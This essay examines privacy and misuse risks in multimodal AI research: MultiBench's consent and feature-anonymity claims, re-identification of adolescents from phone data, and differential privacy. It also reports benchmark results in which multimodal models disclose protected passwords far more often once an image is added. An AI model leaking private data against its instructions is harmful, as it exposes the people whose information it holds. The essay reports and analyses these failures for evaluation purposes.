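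## What privacy and misuse risks do they name, and does combining modalities enlarge them?

Liang and his co-authors hardly mention privacy in the survey, except to say that language models can reproduce sensitive training data. In MultiBench's broader impact statement, Liang and colleagues warn that predictions from recordings of human behaviour can put people's privacy at risk. They mainly mean videos labelled for emotion or personality, and hospital records labelled for disease and death.

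They call user consent crucial and write that the people in their datasets agreed to the public release. But according to the benchmark's documentation, the review boards for MIMIC, the hospital database, waived individual consent because the project did not affect patients' care and the records no longer identified them. For the YouTube videos, consent means the uploader chose a Creative Commons licence, which lets others reuse the video. Someone who chose that licence for a film review was presumably not thinking of emotion recognition.

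### Features and safeguards

The emotion models in MultiBench receive features rather than the videos themselves. These features are numbers that software extracts from the video, such as the positions of facial landmarks, gaze direction and vocal pitch. According to the impact statement, the features are "non-invertible", meaning that nobody can turn them back into a face or a voice, and so they cannot identify the speaker. The documentation describes them only as not easily invertible.

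The conclusion wouldn't follow even from the stronger claim, because data that can't be inverted can still identify someone, as a fingerprint does. The text features are easy to invert. Several of the datasets represent each spoken word as a GloVe vector, a fixed list of 300 numbers, so anyone can look up the words in the public GloVe table. Since the original videos are public too, a search for the transcript might well lead to the speaker.

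Liang and colleagues recommend keeping data and features on each person's device when models are used at scale. They name three safeguards, including federated learning and encryption, but don't test them. In federated learning, each phone or hospital trains the model on its own data and sends only the changes to the model to a central server, which combines them. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it, and some forms allow calculations on the scrambled data.

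Differential privacy adds random noise so that the output hardly depends on any one person. Formally, an algorithm M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data and any set of outcomes O,

P[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ O]

With ε = 0.1, one person's data can make an outcome at most about 10.5% more likely. This guarantee weakens as more modalities are used. If a company publishes one result from people's messages and another from their voices, each with ε = 0.1, the standard guarantee for the pair is only ε = 0.2. This is a worst-case limit, so the actual loss of privacy may be smaller.

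### Anonymity and checks for bias

According to the impact statement, the data contain no personal details or protected attributes such as race or gender. This protects people, but it makes it harder to run the fairness tests that Liang and colleagues plan in the same appendix, because a researcher needs to know which records belong to women to find out whether a model makes more mistakes about women than about men.

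The statement also seems to contradict the main text, which says the hospital dataset includes age, gender and ethnicity. According to the appendix on the dataset, MultiBench uses 17 features from an earlier benchmark, twelve of them measurements that change by the hour and five fixed. Purushotham, Meng and colleagues (2017) list the features in *Benchmark of Deep Learning Models on Large Healthcare MIMIC Datasets*. The fixed ones are age, type of admission, and whether the patient has AIDS, a blood cancer or a cancer that has spread, so MultiBench uses age but not gender or ethnicity.

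The impact statement is right about race and gender, and the main text describes the original database rather than the features the models receive. Those features still include age, which many laws protect, and AIDS status, which is among the most sensitive medical facts even in a record without a name.

Anyone who wants to compare the models' errors by gender or ethnicity must therefore get those attributes from the original database and match them to the patients. This could be worth doing, because 11.2% of the women in the sample that Purushotham and colleagues describe died in hospital, compared with 9.9% of the men. If the 17 features didn't account for that difference, a model would tend to underestimate the women's risk, and researchers couldn't detect this from the features alone.

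Gender is visible to anyone who watches the videos. CMU-MOSEI, a large emotion dataset, was balanced using annotators' records of gender, and ended up with 57% men and 43% women. Leaving gender out of the features adds little anonymity here, but an auditor can easily put it back. For hospital records, one compromise is to keep protected attributes in a separate file that the model never receives and only auditors can open, though that file could still leak.

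### What a phone gives away

*Learning Language and Multimodal Privacy-Preserving Markers of Mood from Mobile Data* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives a better idea of how much such features reveal. It used phone data from 17 adolescents in a project on suicide risk. The project recruited teenagers who had recently attempted suicide, others with suicidal thoughts, and psychiatric patients with no such history. For six months, with their consent, software recorded what they typed and which apps they used. Every morning they rated their mood over the previous day from 0 to 100.

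This produced 1,641 days of data. For each day, the researchers counted how often the teenager typed each of 1,000 common words, summarised the timing of the keystrokes, and recorded the use of 137 apps. They then trained models to predict whether the day's mood was negative, neutral or positive.

Nobody could reconstruct the original messages from these summaries. Yet when the researchers trained a simple neural network to identify the teenager from one day's data, it was correct 93% of the time from words, 92% from apps and 87% from keystroke timings. Random guessing among 17 people would be correct about 6% of the time. Names can't explain much of this accuracy, because only 28 of the 1,000 words were named entities. Identifying a stranger would be harder, because the network had been trained on other days of data from these same teenagers.

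The researchers also tested how much identity remained in the features that a network learns when its only task is to predict mood. To hide it, they trained a second network to reproduce those features from nothing but the user's identity. A penalty pushed this network to use as few features as possible, which singled out those most closely tied to the person. They then added random noise to these features and retrained the last layer to predict mood despite the noise:

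ŷ = g(z_feat + ε ⊙ z_id)

Here ŷ is the predicted mood, g is the last layer, z_feat is the full set of learned features and z_id is the part tied to identity. The noise ε (unrelated to the ε of differential privacy) multiplies z_id entry by entry.

| | Identified from learned features (%) | Identified after noise (%) | Mood F1 before noise | Mood F1 after noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 76.4 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 54.1 |
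| Keystrokes | 55.6 | 25.7 | 51.4 | 42.5 |
| Apps | 85.9 | 66.7 | 52.3 | 49.2 |
| All three | 71.5 | 34.5 | 59.6 | 58.5 |

With all three types of data, the noise halved the identification rate to 34.5% and lowered F1 by only 1.1 points. The drop in F1 is small partly because Liang and colleagues chose to report the most private version whose mood predictions stayed within 5% of the original's, if there was one. The identification rate is also still nearly six times chance, and a more powerful attacker than their simple classifier might do better.

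Combining the data types did not make the teenager easier to identify than the most revealing type alone. Even without the added noise, the combined features identified the teenager 71.5% of the time, compared with 85.9% for apps alone. Adding keystrokes to words lowered identification from 76.4% to 64.2%. A possible reason is that combined data gives the model better evidence about mood, so it relies less on identifying the person and predicting that person's usual mood.

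This result is about what the models retain. The raw data follow a different rule. If Z is the person's identity and X₁ and X₂ are two types of data, then

I(X₁, X₂; Z) = I(X₁; Z) + I(X₂; Z | X₁) ≥ I(X₁; Z)

The last term can't be negative, because an attacker who has both types can always ignore one. The researchers tested the raw data only one type at a time, and with 17 people there was little room to exceed 93% anyway.

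In a larger population, the combination could matter far more. Suppose a person's words match one resident in a thousand, their apps also match one in a thousand, and the two are independent. In a city of a million, each type of data alone would leave about a thousand candidates, but together they would leave about one, so the risk would compound. A company that collects several kinds of raw data therefore increases what a thief could learn, even if a model trained on all of them retains less about each person.

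Liang and colleagues warn healthcare providers and app companies not to use their method yet. They point out that 17 participants are too few for broad claims about teenagers, and that the noise does not formally guarantee privacy. Keeping the data on the phone would not be enough either, because attackers can sometimes reconstruct data from the updates that federated learning sends.

### Does an image make a model leak more?

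For generated content, the survey leaves open whether the known risks of language models are "potentially amplified or reduced" when the data are multimodal. The best way to find out is to compare results for the same text with and without an image. Zhang, Huang and colleagues did this in *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), as part of a benchmark with 32 tasks and 30 models that covers truthfulness, robustness, safety, fairness and privacy.

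Some of the tasks need only text. The researchers gave these to the models without an image, with an unrelated image, and with an image related to the text. The unrelated images were random noise, blocks of colour and ordinary photographs. In one privacy task, the conversation contains personal information such as several people's passwords, along with an instruction not to reveal them. The user then asks for one. For three models, the researchers report how often the model refused:

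| | Text only (%) | Unrelated image (%) | Related image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 38.0 | 27.9 | 13.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 51.0 | 25.7 | 1.5 |
| MiniGPT-4 (Llama 2 version) | 100.0 | 66.8 | 24.0 |

For these models, the answer to the survey's question is "amplified". Adding an unrelated image made every model refuse less often, even though the image contained no private information and no argument for revealing any. This meets the definition of compounding because the models fail more often with both inputs than with text alone, and an image alone gives them no password to reveal. But Zhang and colleagues chose their examples to be instructive, so the average effect across all 30 models may be smaller.

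They offer two explanations. Training a language model on images may weaken the safeguards it learned from text, and training it on skills such as reading text in pictures may make it follow its instructions less closely. As partial evidence for the first, they compare two models built on Llama 2. MiniGPT-4 refused to describe 34% of sexually explicit or otherwise unsafe images, while mPLUG-Owl2 refused none. But the amount of image training is not the only difference between the two models.

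In other tasks, the private information was in the image. On average, the models correctly judged whether an image contained private information 72.3% of the time, but most did no better than chance at judging whether a question about the image asked for private details. The models were also more likely to disclose personal information they could read in an image than personal information about a celebrity shown in a photograph. The celebrity task is closer to the training-data risk described in the survey, because the model has to recall the information.

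Further training can largely stop the leaks. Training on pairs of better and worse answers raised the score of LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model, for resisting leaks from 26.8 to 99.3 out of 100. Its score for recognising privacy risks rose only from 48.3 to 53.8, so the model seems to have learned mainly to refuse. Its scores on the two groups of truthfulness tasks also fell, by six and eight points.

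The results on fairness are more reassuring. When the researchers put stereotypes into practical requests, the models refused 93.8% of the time on average, even with suggestive images, though that figure doesn't isolate the effect of the images. The models were less consistent when asked for their opinion of a stereotype, and agreed significantly more often with stereotypes about age than with those about gender, race or religion. The results of *Edu-MMBias*, in which images brought out biases in GPT-4o, are more similar to the password results.

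These figures all come from tests of an earlier generation of models. The strongest in the benchmark include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024. Proprietary models generally did better than open ones. A developer could easily repeat the password test on a current model, with and without a picture.

### Fake news and deepfakes

The benchmark's models take in images but answer only in text, so it can't test the effects of multimodal output. Multimodal generation does bring ethical problems of its own, in the sense that some of the misuse described in the survey depends on combining modalities. For example, a lip-synced video needs a face and a voice that match, so a text generator can't make one.

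A fake video of a speech may or may not deceive more people than its words, sound or images would alone. A voice may make a false quotation more convincing, and a face may add to the effect, but each modality also gives viewers another chance to notice a mistake, such as lips that move out of time with the words. An experiment could test this by giving one group the transcript of a fake speech, a second the audio, a third the silent video and a fourth the complete video. If the complete video fooled more people than any of its parts, combining the modalities would have increased the risk.
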